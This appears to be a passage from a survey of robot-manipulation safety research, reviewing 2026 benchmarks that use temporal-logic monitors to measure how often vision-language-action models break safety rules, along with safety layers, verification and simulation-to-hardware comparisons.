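Two benchmarks from 2026 use temporal logic to measure how often current VLAs break rules when nothing stops them. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has ten rule templates for kitchen and tabletop work. One forbids the robot from touching clean items after raw food until it has sanitised its gripper. Like SENTINEL's templates, these templates refer to properties such as "raw".

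The automata read the simulator's state 20 times a second, and at that speed the textbook formulas misfire. The template for a stable grasp, for example, is

$$G\big(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable}\;U\;\text{released})\big)$$

With a strong until, a run breaks the rule if it ends while the robot is safely holding a cup, so the software uses weak until where the rule only forbids something. It also replaces "eventually" with a five-second limit and ignores an apparent loss of grasp that lasts a twentieth of a second. It resets the automaton once the robot has recovered from a violation, because an automaton in a dead state can't count further violations.

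Huang and colleagues tested seven robot models, most of them VLAs, with 50 runs per task. On 50 kitchen tasks, the five models tested there broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of runs, and the average rose from 12% on single-step tasks to 60% on the longest. On 40 simpler tabletop tasks, all seven models were tested and broke at least one rule in 3% to 27% of runs. The models also broke rules in successful runs, at a rate of 0.7 to 4.1 violations per hundred occasions on which a rule applied.

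The paper concludes that the most capable models are often the least safe on complex tasks. The evidence is weak because it comes from five models and the correlation is not statistically significant. On the tabletop tasks, the more successful models were clearly safer. A comparison of three training methods for a single model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, is more convincing. Its success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but it still broke a rule in about one in twenty risky moments.

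Asking for safety in the prompt helped very little. A short request lowered the share of runs with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4% and the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%. A long list of rules lowered them to 65.1% and 6.9%. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model breaks a rule in only 35.5% of runs, so the two tests must have counted violations differently.

The monitor seems reliable when it reports a violation. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it found in recordings of people operating the robots. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the monitor had passed, so the audit provides little evidence about what the monitor misses.

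### ManiGuard: safe, successful or idle

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, designed 200 tasks for a robot arm in which success and safety are separate. In the jar tasks, for example, the robot has to close a jar before lifting it and must not drop or topple it:

$$(\text{jar on table}\;W\;\text{jar closed}) \;\wedge\; G\,\text{jar intact}$$

The team's released files use the letter U for this weak until, so anyone who compiled them with standard software would get the strong version.

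With the correct reading, a robot that does nothing keeps every rule, which distorts the scores. Without extra training, three VLAs appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs while completing almost none of the tasks. In many of these runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report violations among the runs in which it did:

$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of runs with contact} \times \text{violation rate given contact}$$

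Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) were fine-tuned on demonstrations that were both successful and safe. After fine-tuning, $\pi_{0.5}$ made contact in 84% of runs, up from 41%, but the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54% to 21%, so its overall violation rate fell from 22.3% to 17.5%. An older model, $\pi_0$, also became safer when it made contact, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it attempted much more.

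After this training, the four models completed 7.5% to 29.8% of the tasks safely. Between 6% and 21% of their successful runs broke a rule on the way. No model reached 2% safe success on two of the six kinds of task: placing an object in a drawer or cabinet, and cleaning a dusty container before filling it. More demonstrations of the drawer and cabinet tasks did not fix this.

Peng and colleagues also trained three versions of each of three models, one with no safety rule in the prompt, one with the rule in English and one with the rule as a formula. They tested each version with the prompt format used in its training. The table shows the share of runs with contact that had no violation.

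| Task and model | No rule | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

English helped all three models on the jar tasks, and more than the formula did. On the stacking tasks, where the robot must not topple or drop anything, neither format helped consistently, possibly because a sentence can specify that the jar should be closed first but can't make the robot's movements steadier. Each figure comes from at most 84 runs, so the differences on the stacking tasks could easily be due to chance.

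Further tests kept the rule the same and changed one other thing at a time, which was the colour of the main object, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room. $\pi_{0.5}$ lost the most safe successes when the room or colour changed, while SmolVLA had almost none left when the instruction was reworded. The automata worked unchanged in every condition, but they used the simulator's true state. A monitor that relied on a camera might also be less reliable in a new room.

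### Which guarantees survive

| Guarantee with named actions | With continuous motions |
|---|---|
| The verdict on a run is correct if the labels are | Survives |
| No permitted action breaks the rule | Survives only if software can predict the whole motion |
| The guarantee covers any planner | Survives for a filter, but not for a model trained to follow formulas |
| A new building needs only new labels and a new map | Usually lost, because the backup policy or safety equations also change |

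The first guarantee is less useful for policies that output motions than for those that output named actions. A monitor that correctly detects a toppled glass from its final position is too late to prevent the fall. To prevent it, the monitor must predict more than the next instant. Logic-VLA's drone, for example, carries out 40 actions, or four seconds of flight, before the model processes new images.

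For outputs that are truly continuous, software can't test every option, but it can correct the one that the model proposes. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety layer that does this. The layer needs the robot's exact state, an equation for the constraint, and motion of the form

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + G(s)\,a$$

in which the action $a$ has a proportional effect on how the state $s$ changes. (Here $G$ is a matrix, not "always".) An engineer can often meet these conditions for keeping an arm out of a fixed region. It is much harder to write an equation for whether a stack of plates will topple.

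*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reduces the problem by separating the safety decision from the large model. The large model interprets the images and the instruction, while a small module chooses motions using simple readings such as distances to obstacles. The module is small enough for existing tools to verify. This verification covers collisions, but a rule about raw meat still depends on recognising the meat. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise describes such guarantees as relative to "the encoded constraint and interface".

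Logic-VLA and the models in the two benchmarks have only statistical assurance, which applies to the conditions of the test. To check whether such figures carry over to hardware, Peng and colleagues ran three models on a physical arm in four matched settings, with 30 runs per model in each setting. Across the twelve combinations, simulated and physical rates of safe success were closely correlated (0.88), but violation rates were not (0.09). A human operator judged the physical runs, and the scenes matched only roughly, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a low violation rate in simulation is poor evidence that a physical robot will rarely break the rules.
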